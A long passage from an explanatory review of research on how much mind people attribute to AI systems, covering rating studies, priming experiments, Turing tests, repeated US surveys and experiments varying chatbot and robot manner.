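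AlphaZero (Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi), the humanoid robot Sophia and Tesla's Full Self-Driving car were rated near the top for agency, alongside Cicero. Alexa, Siri, the Roomba, Jennie and the image generator DALL-E were rated clearly lower. The chatbots ChatGPT, Replika (a companion) and Wysa (for mental health) fell roughly in the middle, and their agency ratings did not differ significantly from one another.

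The paper compares Cicero's agency to a chicken's in one place and to a toddler's in another. Both comparisons are correct, since Cicero's rating did not differ significantly from either. But the toddler comparison makes Cicero's result sound more impressive than it is, because toddlers are notoriously bad at planning and self-control, and participants thought a toddler could feel far more than any of the AIs.

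### What the ratings followed

Jennie was rated lowest of any AI in agency and highest in experience, so the same qualities did not raise both ratings. Agency ratings were higher for AIs with more strategic ability, while experience ratings were higher for those with lifelike bodies. Jennie was described as having realistic movements, facial expressions and responses to touch.

Overall capability explains the agency ratings poorly. AlphaZero scored higher than ChatGPT, although AlphaZero can only play three board games and ChatGPT can discuss almost anything. DALL-E was described as producing highly detailed and unique images, but it scored well below a car described as needing human supervision. People seem to have responded to one kind of ability, choosing a series of actions to reach a goal, which is to be expected because one of the two questions is about plans and goals.

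Ratings of experience barely varied with capability. ChatGPT's rating did not differ significantly from those of Alexa, Siri or the Roomba, or even from those of a rock and a hard drive. Replika scored slightly higher than ChatGPT, perhaps because its description said it has a virtual human-like body and provides emotional support. But Wysa, whose description also mentioned empathic conversation and a virtual penguin-like body, scored no higher than ChatGPT.

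AgentGPT, a program that breaks a task into smaller ones and carries them out, scored a little higher than ChatGPT on agency, but this may not show that people see more agency in a more capable system. Ladak and colleagues do not say which language model AgentGPT ran on, though its name suggests one of the GPT models that also power ChatGPT. If so, the two had much the same underlying ability and differed in the software around it. The descriptions participants read could also explain the gap by themselves. Participants read that AgentGPT works "autonomously" and can achieve "complex goals", and then rated how well it works towards goals. They read that ChatGPT can hold conversations, answer questions and provide information.

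The same problem affects the whole study, because participants didn't use any of the systems as part of it. Someone who had never heard of Cicero knew only that it negotiates, deceives and competes with the best human players, so they were rating a claim about its capability without having seen it succeed or fail. The advantage of this method is that every description had the same length, structure and phrasing, which removes much of the influence of conversational style, at least for unfamiliar systems. Under these conditions, described strategic ability had a modest effect on ratings of agency and almost none on ratings of experience.

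First-hand use does not seem to raise ratings of experience above the minimum for most people either. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how mock jurors divide fault when an AI system has contributed to some harm. At the end, they asked their 199 American participants questions adapted from the same scales about the AI systems the participants themselves use. Two-thirds answered 0 for both pain and pleasure. The participants were rating 2026 systems, which can do far more than any system in the 2025 study.

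Ladak and colleagues also measured moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, and the ranking changed again. They asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible. The Tesla scored highest of the AIs at 54.58, which was not significantly different from a chimpanzee's score. Cicero, which ranked first in ordinary agency, scored higher than only the Roomba and AlphaZero. The researchers suggest that people were thinking about how much harm each system could do. A car can kill someone, unlike a program that plays Diplomacy. Agency ratings predicted moral agency across the AIs, but agency and experience together accounted for only 11% of the variation.

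### Earlier comparisons

Smaller studies had already suggested that a human-like body raises ratings considerably. In *Mind the Robot!*, which Ladak and colleagues summarise, Jacobs and colleagues used pictures and short descriptions of eight real machines, none of them a language model. The human-like robots Sophia and Atlas ranked highest. The Roomba ranked lowest for experience, and Beam, a screen on wheels for video calls, ranked lowest for agency. Beam can take part in an intelligent conversation because a person steers it and speaks through it, but participants apparently understood that the intelligence was the caller's.

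People rated all eight machines as having more agency than a human fetus and less than a frog. Ladak and colleagues also describe a study by Hwang and Won in which 36 American students rated Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant above "a computer" on both dimensions. As in Thellman and colleagues' review, this ordering doesn't follow capability.

Scott and colleagues (2023) showed online workers short videos of GPT-3, Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner, and the workers perceived some degree of consciousness in all three. This is more evidence that people have a low threshold for perceiving consciousness. Since they perceived some even in the vacuum cleaner, we can infer little about GPT-3's capability from their perceiving some in it.

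### Above an infant or below an ant

*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, a conference poster (Stone, 2025), seems to contradict Ladak and colleagues' 2025 ratings, in which every AI was rated clearly lower in agency than an ant. Stone's 529 participants rated ChatGPT higher than infants, animals and robots on a factor called Thinking, and lower only than adults.

The two studies agree about feelings. In Stone's, ChatGPT scored lower on Experience than everything except robots. The studies disagree only about cognitive abilities, and the wording of the questions could easily explain why. ChatGPT can recall the date of a battle and explain a joke, which infants and dogs can't, so it should have scored higher than they did if Thinking consisted mostly of items about knowledge, memory and reasoning. Items about planning and self-control could instead favor even an ant. The ant was described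 as building nests, finding food and defending its colony, while ChatGPT was described as waiting to respond to text.

Of the 40 capacities Chen and colleagues asked about, "working toward a goal" belongs to the mind group, on which people rated language models highest, and "exercising self-restraint" belongs to the much lower-rated heart group. The agency score in the 2025 study combines one capacity from each. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the two group averages are about 61 and 27, and their midpoint is 44. Two-item agency scores can therefore look low even when people rate a chatbot's memory and knowledge highly. This arithmetic is only a rough guide because the averages cover whole groups of items. Stone's abstract also does not list the questions behind the Thinking factor.

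If this explanation is right, ratings of Thinking are the most likely to rise with capability, because language models have improved so visibly in knowledge and reasoning. These ratings are also the most open to the objection that raters are only grading performance.

### GPT-3 against ELIZA

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 160 people talked to a mental health companion based on GPT-3 and 150 talked to a version of ELIZA, a weaker system, before rating the one they had used. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers first told a third of the participants that the agent had no motives, a third that it cared about the user's well-being, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Participants then talked to the agent for about half an hour to decide whether they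 would recommend it to a friend.

The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 7, from the supplementary tables that Pataranutaporn and colleagues published with the paper.

| System and what users were told | Empathetic | Trustworthy | Seemed human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no motives | 4.15 | 4.59 | 3.22 |
| GPT-3, manipulative | 3.88 | 3.81 | 3.31 |
| GPT-3, caring | 5.24 | 5.13 | 3.98 |
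| ELIZA, no motives | 1.49 | 1.88 | 1.18 |
| ELIZA, manipulative | 1.62 | 2.02 | 1.30 |
| ELIZA, caring | 1.96 | 1.83 | 1.26 |

GPT-3 scored far higher than ELIZA, regardless of what people had heard about it. The gap was much larger than any between two AIs in the ratings based on descriptions. This goes against the idea that people respond to any chatbot that can keep a conversation going as they would to a better one. ELIZA's scores are also strikingly low for a program with a reputation for seeming human. Its users in 2023 had probably used better chatbots, and they overwhelmingly agreed that it often said things that made no sense.

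The description people were given affected their ratings only for the stronger system. Describing GPT-3 as caring raised its ratings for empathy and trustworthiness, while none of the differences between the ELIZA groups in the table was statistically significant. A floor effect can't fully explain this, because although ELIZA's scores had little room to fall, they had room to rise by several points. More likely, a description affects people's impression only if the conversation is consistent with it, and it is hard to keep believing that an agent cares about you when it keeps repeating itself and missing the point.

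MIT News reports that 88% of those told that the agent was caring believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral statement and 44% for the malicious one. The 88% can't include ELIZA's users, because the averages published for those who saw caring motives in it fit a group of only 15 people out of 150. Being told that ELIZA cared evidently convinced very few of its users.

The experiment compared only two systems, so it can't show whether ratings keep rising with capability or level off. Its questions were also about empathy, trust and seeming human, which are related to mind attribution but not the same. A person can call a reply empathetic because it is kindly worded, without attributing a mind to the system that wrote it.

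### Passing for human

Turing tests measure how often people mistake a machine for a human. They are named after Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One research group at UC San Diego has run three large versions. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) used social media to recruit players for a public website. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with one partner, human or machine, then judged which it was. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) repeated this with 500 paid participants. In the third version, from 2025, interrogators talked to a human and a machine side by side and judged which was the human (UC San Diego, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*).

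| Partner | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% (best prompt) | 50% | – |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% (best prompt) | 54% | – |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 21% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, with a persona | – | – | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | – | – | 73% |
| Humans | 66% | 67% | – |

The percentages show how often interrogators judged their partner to be human. In the 2025 version, interrogators had to choose which of two partners, a machine and a person, was human, so 73% means that they picked GPT-4.5 over the person nearly three times in four.

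The prompt, the written instructions that told a model how to behave, mattered at least as much as which model it was, although the table seems to show success rising with capability from ELIZA to GPT-4.5. In 2023, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 49.7% depending on its prompt. In 2025, GPT-4.5 succeeded 73% of the time with a persona to play and 36% without one. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, a far less capable system.

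The 2023 test comes closer than most to holding style constant, because the researchers gave four of the same prompts to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 did better with every prompt (17% against 5%, 24% against 14%, 31% against 20%, and 50% against 14%), although GPT-3.5 played as few as 21 games with some of them. A year later, when both models again used the same prompt, GPT-4 scored 54% and GPT-3.5 scored 50%, and the difference was no longer significant. The 2024 prompt was a lightly edited version of one with which GPT-3.5 had scored only 14% in 28 games, so something other than the prompt must explain its rise to 50%, perhaps a change in participants or luck. Identical instructions also don't guarantee an identical style. A stronger model may be better at staying in character, and this could account for part of its advantage.

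A model that showed everything it could do would have been identified as a machine. The most successful prompt in 2023 asked for a young person who types carelessly, swears now and then, knows little and is bad at maths. Telling models to make more spelling mistakes generally helped them pass as human. When interrogators in 2024 gave reasons for their verdicts, 43% of the reasons concerned linguistic style and 24% concerned social and emotional qualities such as humour. Only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning, and that category included knowing too much.

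*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-5, with more than 3,800 human judges across two series of studies. Judges read a short story involving something like irony or deception, then two explanations of it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. They had to identify either the machine's explanation or the human's. Their sensitivity scores, where 0 means guessing, were 1.36 for finding GPT-4's explanation and 1.10 for finding the human's. With GPT-5, the scores dropped to 0.77 and 0.27.

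People found GPT-5 harder than GPT-4 to tell from a human, but much of the difference was in surface features of the text. GPT-4's answers had been recognizable mainly because they were longer, and GPT-5's were much closer to human length. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors could still identify the source 92.5% of the time, down from 98.3% for GPT-4, but most judges missed these clues. Readers can therefore confuse humans and machines because they overlook evidence in the text, as well as because the machine writes well. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish test in which judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games and wrong in 16, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to cause the model difficulty.

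Interrogators in these tests judge whether they are talking to a human, not whether a machine has a mind. Those who mistake a machine for a human are attributing a mind to a person who isn't there, as did the ELIZA users who refused to believe that it was a program. Deciding "machine" leaves open whether the machine can think. Interrogators also took about a third of the human players for machines, but presumably none of those interrogators would have concluded, on learning the truth, that the person had no mind. People who knew that Cicero was a program still attributed more agency to it than to ChatGPT. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

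Passing for human is indirectly relevant to the question. A system that passes can produce nearly every social cue available in text, and those cues may lead users to attribute more mind to it even when they know it is an AI, but the pass rate doesn't measure that effect.

### Same manner, different strength

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people rate the minds of weaker and stronger models that share a conversational style. The closest study with human participants, by Kadambi and colleagues, varied how competent a chatbot seemed independently of how warm it was. Fifty-eight people talked with Gemini 2.0, a Google model that the researchers had instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal competence and warmth.

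Participants clearly noticed the differences in competence. Trust rose by about two points on a seven-point scale from minimal to medium competence, and by another third of a point at the maximal level, but perceived human-likeness did not change significantly with competence. Warmth raised human-likeness by about a point from the minimal to the medium level, but the further rise at the maximal level was not statistically significant, so if any response saturated in this experiment, it was the response to warmth.

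The experiment found no effect of competence on how human-like people rated the chatbot. This is evidence against the idea that people simply attribute more mind to more capable systems, and it is stronger than most because people saw all three levels of competence. But people may still attribute more agency to more capable systems, since someone might well think that a brilliant, cold system plans and reasons better than a bumbling one without finding it any more human. The same model also produced every reply, so the experiment tested a strong system imitating a weak one, and its mistakes may not resemble those of a system that really is weak.

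Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, compared different assistant models, but used other language models to play the users. They measured the share of messages in which a simulated user treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking what it thought. This share ranged only from 32.2% to 35.4% across four assistant models, but from 17.8% to 52.9% across the models playing the user. The four assistants were all current models, and the researchers had not chosen them to represent graded levels of capability, so the small difference between them doesn't establish saturation. Yan and colleagues also warn that simulated users are not people. They cite a parallel study in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to human users than to simulated ones, so a simulation may miss an effect that capability has on people.

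## Has attribution risen as AI has improved since 2021?

Researchers can also compare weaker and stronger systems by asking the public the same questions every few years. Surveys since 2021 amount to a natural test because AI has improved so much in that time. ChatGPT did not exist at the end of 2021, but three years later chatbots could write working software and discuss almost any subject at length, and they have improved a great deal since. If people attribute more mind to more capable systems, ratings should have risen clearly and kept rising.

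### Three waves of one survey

The most useful series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit, began in late 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the first waves. For each wave, the researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of American adults who had not taken part before. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how capable current AIs are of thinking analytically, being rational, experiencing emotions and having feelings. The average of the four ratings is the survey's mind perception index. The researchers also asked whether any current AI is sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering.

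| Survey | Respondents | Mind perception index | Say a sentient AI already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 45.5 | 18% |
| April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 48.6 | 19% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 45.6 (unweighted) | 17% (unweighted) |

The ratings were already high in 2021. Before seeing any results, four of the researchers predicted a range for each answer, and mind perception was higher than they predicted. The survey took place a year before ChatGPT and about seven months before a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, made headlines by arguing that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Nearly one in five Americans already thought that a sentient AI existed, though very few could have talked to anything like today's chatbots.

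The index then rose by about three points. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 results from 2021 and 2023. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found significant changes in only nine, including mind perception. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance from testing many results at once, but they describe public opinion as largely consistent between the two years.

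By the end of 2024 the rise had apparently disappeared. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a figure of 45.6, which isn't strictly comparable with the earlier two because it is a raw average. For 2021 and 2023 the researchers gave some people's answers more weight than others' so that the sample would match the US census. Weighting would probably change the 2024 average by no more than a point or so, because it reduced the 1,099 respondents only to an effective sample of 1,023, which means that most people's answers counted about equally.

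Chance is a bigger worry. The published standard errors imply that individual scores on the index have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the difference between two surveys of this size has a margin of error of roughly two points. The rise and the fall are both only slightly larger than that. The researchers warned in 2023 that "trends should be interpreted with caution" because they had only two waves, and they repeated the warning after the third.

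The share of people who think a sentient AI exists hardly moved, although the period included the Lemoine affair, the release of ChatGPT and much public argument about whether chatbots might be conscious. Changes of one or two percentage points are well within the margin of error, so the true share could have risen or fallen slightly, but a large increase, say from 18% to 30%, would have been obvious.

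A later wave may change this picture. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions that the institute ran the survey again in 2025, together with a supplement, but the trend series the institute published the following month still ended in 2024. The published results therefore stop before AI agents spread and before much of the improvement that would make the test most interesting.

### What went up in 2023

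The index averages two questions about thinking with two about feeling, so, as with any combined mind score, a change in the average doesn't show which kind of attribution changed. The 2023 report singles out one of the four capacities, thinking analytically, as having risen. A rise of about 12 points in that item alone would have produced the whole change in the index, but so would a rise of about six points in each thinking item with no change in the feeling items.

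Other AIMS data suggest that people do distinguish between these capacities. In mid-2023, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, asked a further 1,099 Americans about 14 capacities of current language models and examined which ones people rated similarly. Analytical thinking was grouped with rationality and, more surprisingly, with friendliness towards humans. Emotions and feelings formed a separate group, and seeking power, having their own motivations and setting their own goals formed another.

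The rise up to 2023 fits the idea that people attribute more agency, but not more experience, to AI as it becomes more capable. People may also simply have seen or heard of ChatGPT solving problems and given it credit for solving them. But if analytical ability caused the rise, it is odd that the index fell back by the end of 2024, when the models were considerably better at analysis.

One possible reason is that many respondents weren't judging any system they knew. In the 2024 survey, 48% reported no experience with robots or AIs of any kind listed, and only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with one. The survey also told people that robots and AIs are "intelligent entities built by humans", which might lead people without a firm opinion to rate them higher on thinking. Respondents who don't know any particular system are rating AI on what they have picked up about it in general,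 so their ratings can change with its capability only if they hear about it.

### How a poll can find 10% or two-thirds

In 2024 Colombatto and Fleming published a survey of 300 US residents, about two-thirds of whom gave ChatGPT at least some possibility of being conscious. But in the 2023 AIMS supplement, only 10% said that ChatGPT was sentient. The University of Waterloo's announcement of Colombatto and Fleming's survey included the argument that public attitudes like these should be a key consideration in designing and regulating AI, and a regulator who took that advice would want to know which figure to use.

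Most of the gap probably comes from the answer options. AIMS respondents could choose yes, no or not sure. Colombatto and Fleming used a scale from 1 to 100, which also appears in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. A score of 1 means that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences", and 100 means that it clearly does. Anyone who chose 2 or above counted towards the two-thirds.

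The same 100 people could easily produce both results. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer on the scale from 1 to 100 | People | Above the minimum? | Likely answer to "Is ChatGPT sentient?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | No | No |
| 2–15 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 16–70 | 37 | Yes | Not sure |
| 71–100 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

On the graded scale, 67 of them see some possibility of consciousness, counting everyone who doesn't rule it out. On the simple question, 10 say yes, meaning they believe AI is conscious.

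The same survey answers can support opposite headlines. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked a representative sample of American adults how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience already existed. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. At least half of the respondents therefore gave a probability of 5% or more, which would support the headline that most Americans think AI might have experiences. But the median respondent also thought it about 95% likely that no such system existed, which would support the opposite headline. Given the mean, at most about a third of respondents could have put the probability at 50% or higher.

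Answers also depend on which system the question is about. In the 2023 supplement, 20% of respondents said that some existing AI was sentient, twice as many as said so of ChatGPT. At least half of those who believed in a sentient AI were therefore thinking of something else, or of nothing in particular. ChatGPT was by then the best-known AI in the world and among the most capable available to the public, so it should have been the obvious candidate if capability was what convinced people. These respondents may have been thinking of a humanoid robot or a secret laboratory system, but the survey had no question about this.

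The key terms also differ from poll to poll. AIMS defines sentience by happiness and suffering, while Dreksler and colleagues' definition of subjective experience also covers seeing and hearing. A person who thinks a camera-equipped robot perceives its surroundings but can't suffer could reasonably answer the two polls differently. Wording matters more because people don't hold these opinions firmly. Dreksler and colleagues' respondents rated their confidence in their own forecasts at about 53 out of 100 on average.

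### Who takes the survey

Even with identical wording, results depend on where researchers find their respondents. In late 2024 the AIMS team put its questions to two samples at the same time. One came from Ipsos and other large survey panels, and is the sample in the table of waves above. The other consisted of 1,510 people recruited through the representative-sample option on Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies and many academic psychologists find participants.

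| | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| A sentient AI already exists: yes | 17% | 11% |
| A sentient AI already exists: no | 45% | 64% |
| A sentient AI already exists: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Mind perception index | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. The five-point gap in the mind perception index is larger than any change AIMS has recorded over time. If a researcher had surveyed Prolific users in 2024 and compared the results with the 2023 AIMS figures, the index would have appeared to fall by eight points and the share of believers from 19% to 11%. Most of that apparent drop would have come from the switch to Prolific.

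The Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal and much more familiar with AI, but these differences don't explain the gap. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in the index came from the characteristics they had measured, including age, income, politics and exposure to AI. Together, these should have made the Prolific sample's score about two points higher than the other sample's, but it was five points lower. Something the researchers did not measure separates the two groups, so they doubt that adjusting for demographics can make Prolific data stand in for a national sample.

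Careless answering might account for some of the 17 percentage points. If one person in ten on the large panels clicked at random among yes, no and not sure, these people would supply about three of those points. AIMS removes people who fail an attention check halfway through, but a single check won't catch everyone. Nothing published so far tests this explanation, but the possibility is a reason to be wary of small percentages, particularly when a poll reports that one person in six or one in ten holds some striking belief.

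Polls can still show a trend despite these biases, but only if they use the same wording and recruit respondents the same way each time. A bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out when the years are compared.

### People who know what the systems can do

Dreksler and colleagues also surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers' median probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 was 1%, compared with the public's 5%, and their mean was 12%, compared with 16%. If the public's results were flat because people hadn't noticed how capable AI has become, those who follow the field closely should have given higher estimates than the public.

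Knowing what AI can do evidently doesn't lead most AI researchers to see experience in it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers also know how the systems work, and someone who can explain a chatbot's reply by its training has less need to explain it by feelings. Knowing what AI can do could increase attribution while knowing how it works reduces it, and the survey can't separate the two effects. The survey also doesn't cover agency, which researchers might attribute quite freely.

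Dreksler and colleagues asked the public and AI researchers whether an AI would need subjective experience to match humans at various tasks. A majority of the public thought it would need experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task for which a majority of the researchers thought so.

If the public means this, progress in AI should eventually change people's minds about AI experience. Someone who believes that only something with feelings can be a good therapist, and then meets a machine that performs well as a therapist, could conclude that the machine has feelings, that therapy never required feelings, or that the machine isn't really doing therapy. The AI researchers' answers are what one would expect from people who have already reached the second conclusion. If the public follows them, each new achievement will persuade people that the task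 doesn't require feelings, and their ratings of AI experience won't change.

The AIMS results through 2024 fit that pattern better than they fit a gradual rise in attribution. The 2026 answers from Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors also fit it, since most saw no capacity for pain or pleasure in the AI systems they used. That study had no earlier wave for comparison and did not use a national sample, but it gives no sign that two more years of rapid progress led people to attribute feelings to AI.

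### Whether capability deserves the credit

More than AI's capabilities changed between the surveys. Respondents in 2023 reported seeing significantly more news and stories about AI than those in 2021, and Pauketat and colleagues suggest that media coverage contributed to the shifts in opinion. Much of that coverage was about danger. In March 2023, a month before the second wave began, well-known academics and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. Perceived threat from AI was also among the nine results that rose.

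But fear alone is a poor explanation for the rise in mind perception. In the 2023 supplement, people who felt more threatened by AI attributed less mind to language models, and people who attributed more mind trusted AI more. Coverage could still have raised both average perceived threat and average mind perception if some people read about the risk of extinction and others read about a chatbot that passes exams. Since every wave surveyed different people, AIMS can't show whose views changed or what they had read.

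Another significant change between 2021 and 2023 was that Americans became more concerned about the treatment of animal-like companion robots. Moral concern is not the same as mind attribution, but the two tend to go together, and robot pets improved far less than chatbots in those 18 months. At least some of the change in these surveys therefore probably reflects a general shift in how people thought about AI, including machines that had hardly changed.

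More people also used chatbots, and frequent users tend to give higher ratings, so the average could rise even if greater capability had no effect. Products changed too, and developers decide how their chatbots talk about themselves. A company could lower ratings of experience by training its chatbot to say it has no feelings, even while making the model more capable. Product design or people's rising expectations of software could therefore offset a real effect of capability, hiding it in the AIMS figures.

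That possibility makes it hard to rule out any influence of capability, but a strong, simple effect is difficult to reconcile with the results. Some opposing force would have had to grow at almost exactly the same rate as AI improved for the index to end 2024 within a point or so of where it started. A simpler explanation is that most Americans formed their opinions about machine minds before they had encountered a capable AI system, and that AI progress up to 2024 gave them little reason to change those opinions.

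## Which features of a system's behaviour raise the mind people see in it?

Americans' ratings of how much mind AI in general has barely changed as the technology improved, but ratings of a particular chatbot or robot can differ a good deal depending on how it talks and how other people describe it. This suggests that people attribute a mind to a system because of its style, especially what it says about itself, and that its ability matters little. The main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers kept a system's ability the same and changed only its words, its manner or how it was introduced.

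### Self-reflection, feelings and facts

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, studied which features of a chatbot's text make the chatbot seem conscious. They held 39 conversations with Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus and picked out 99 passages. Three researchers then scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features: self-reflection (treating oneself as a distinct being and examining one's inner states), logical reasoning, empathy (recognising other people's feelings), emotionality (expressing one's own feelings), knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and the expression of distinct views.

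Next, 123 South Korean adults read all 99 passages, knowing that an AI had written them, and rated how conscious the AI seemed in each from 1 to 5. The researchers ran a separate regression for each participant to estimate how much that person's ratings rose or fell with each feature when the other seven stayed the same. For example, someone who gave 4s to passages full of self-reflection and 2s to otherwise similar passages without it would have a large positive weight for self-reflection. A single regression on everyone's average ratings could have hidden disagreement, because a feature that raised half the participants' ratings and lowered the other half's would seem to have no effect.

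The eight features predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 people. Among those 82, self-reflection raised perceived consciousness for 39 people, expressed emotion raised it for 35, and an emphasis on knowledge lowered it for 39. Empathy made little difference. Fluency raised perceived consciousness for one group and lowered it for another. Another group responded mainly to unexpected replies, which fits the earlier finding that people attribute more mind to unpredictable gadgets.

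Comșa finds the result for knowledge surprising because some theories treat competence as central to seeming human. She suggests that the chatbot's intelligence may have been so great, or so alien, that it seemed less human. A more mundane explanation is that a passage full of facts reads like an encyclopedia. Interrogators in Turing tests also sometimes said that one reason they thought they were talking to a machine was that it knew too much.

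Thirty-nine people are fewer than a third of the participants, so these effects were far from universal. A chatbot that talks about its inner life will impress a sizeable minority but may leave many others unmoved.

The bigger limitation is that one model wrote every passage. Kang and colleagues conclude that intelligence and consciousness are "orthogonal dimensions" in people's judgments of AI, meaning they vary independently, but their experiment can't show this. Claude 3 Opus was equally capable whether it listed facts or described its feelings, and participants never saw it succeed or fail at a task. A passage can also sound knowledgeable but be full of errors. To test whether stronger models seem more conscious, the researchers would have needed passages from weak and strong models that scored about the same on all eight features.

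### What other people say about the system

People may also attribute more mind to a system because of what they have heard about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment with short videos more fully and add a second experiment. They based the videos on Dennett's stances. The machine video explained how language models generate text, the tool video covered the tasks they suit, and the companion video described them as potential social partners with agency and intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

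In the first experiment, with 470 people, the companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each on a scale from 1 to 7. It had no detectable effect on ratings of physiological capacities.

| Capacities | Companion video | Machine, tool or no video |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video's effect remained when the researchers left out the five of the 40 capacities that the video mentioned. Participants therefore seem to have drawn further conclusions rather than only repeating what they had heard, although they could also have guessed which answers were expected. The machine and tool videos did not push ratings below those of people who had seen no video, so a few minutes on how a model works evidently did little to change the minds of people who already attributed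 some mental capacities to it.

Stone, by contrast, found no effect of news framing. The companion video probably influenced people more than most news stories would, because it spent several minutes describing what kind of thing a language model is. A news story can make AI sound promising or dangerous without suggesting anything about whether AI has intentions.

In August 2025, nine months after the first experiment, Chen and colleagues repeated it with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. Average ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed (2.14 and 2.19). AI models had improved in the meantime, so cognitive ratings would be expected to rise if people attributed more mind to more capable systems. The fall is only weak evidence against that idea, though, because the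 researchers screened the first group by how much they said they knew about AI and the second by how often they used language models.

The second experiment also included a small test of whether a system's performance affects these ratings. Before rating language models, some participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot that gave wrong answers half the time. Among people who had seen the companion or tool video, those who did this task first gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated first, but not lower emotional ratings. The task made no significant difference across all four groups, so this is only weak evidence that seeing a system fail leads people to attribute less thinking to it, but not less feeling.

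### One robot with three manners

A robot's manner can affect how much mind people see in it, even when its body and task stay the same. For *Mind Perception in HRI*, Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) filmed Pepper, a humanoid robot, giving a man a timed attention test. The friendly Pepper had yellow eyes, spoke informally, moved its hands as it talked and said things like "good job". The neutral one had white eyes, looked away, made no gestures and gave no feedback. The authoritarian one had red eyes, stared at the man and hurried him along.

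Sixty people watched the friendly and neutral versions of the robot and chose which one better fitted each of the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues. On average, they chose the friendly robot for 6.95 of the 11 experience items and 4.68 of the 7 agency items. Most preferred it for joy (92%), communication (88%) and thought (75%), but participants showed no clear preference for planning, memory or self-control, the capacities one would most associate with doing a task well.

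Friendliness also changed which feelings people saw in the robot. More than three-quarters thought the neutral robot was more capable of fear and of rage than the friendly one. The authoritarian robot also seemed to have more of a mind than the neutral one. Of 43 other people who compared the two, 77% chose the authoritarian robot as more conscious and 84% as having more personality. An expressive robot may therefore seem to have more of a mind than a neutral one even when its manner is unpleasant.

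The forced choice makes these results look more dramatic than they are. Participants had to pick one robot for every item, even if they thought neither had the capacity. Eighty-eight per cent chose the friendly Pepper as more capable of hunger, though presumably very few of them thought it could feel hungry. The experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The versions also differed in eye colour, gaze, voice, gestures and wording, so nobody can tell which of these mattered.

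Other experiments have found weaker effects. Cucciniello and colleagues cite one in which giving a humanoid robot a sociable rather than a competitive personality made no significant difference to how much mind people perceived in it. In another, a robot's introduction and behaviour affected mind perception in a virtual setting but not in a real one. A robot in the same room may already provide so many cues that a change of manner adds little, or people may notice manner mainly when they compare two videos.

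### Cues that developers control

Companies choose many of these features when they design a product. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews research showing that people treat software more like a social partner when designers give it a human-like name, a voice, small talk and a stable persona. A developer can add any of these to a model without making it better at mathematics or programming. OpenAI now lets ChatGPT's users adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, and has described its goal as control over "how ChatGPT feels to use—not just what it can do".

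Memory is harder to classify as a social cue or a capability. A chatbot that asks how yesterday's job interview went may seem to care about the user, but it can also do something useful that a chatbot without memory can't. An experiment that compares the two chatbots therefore changes both the social cue and the capability.

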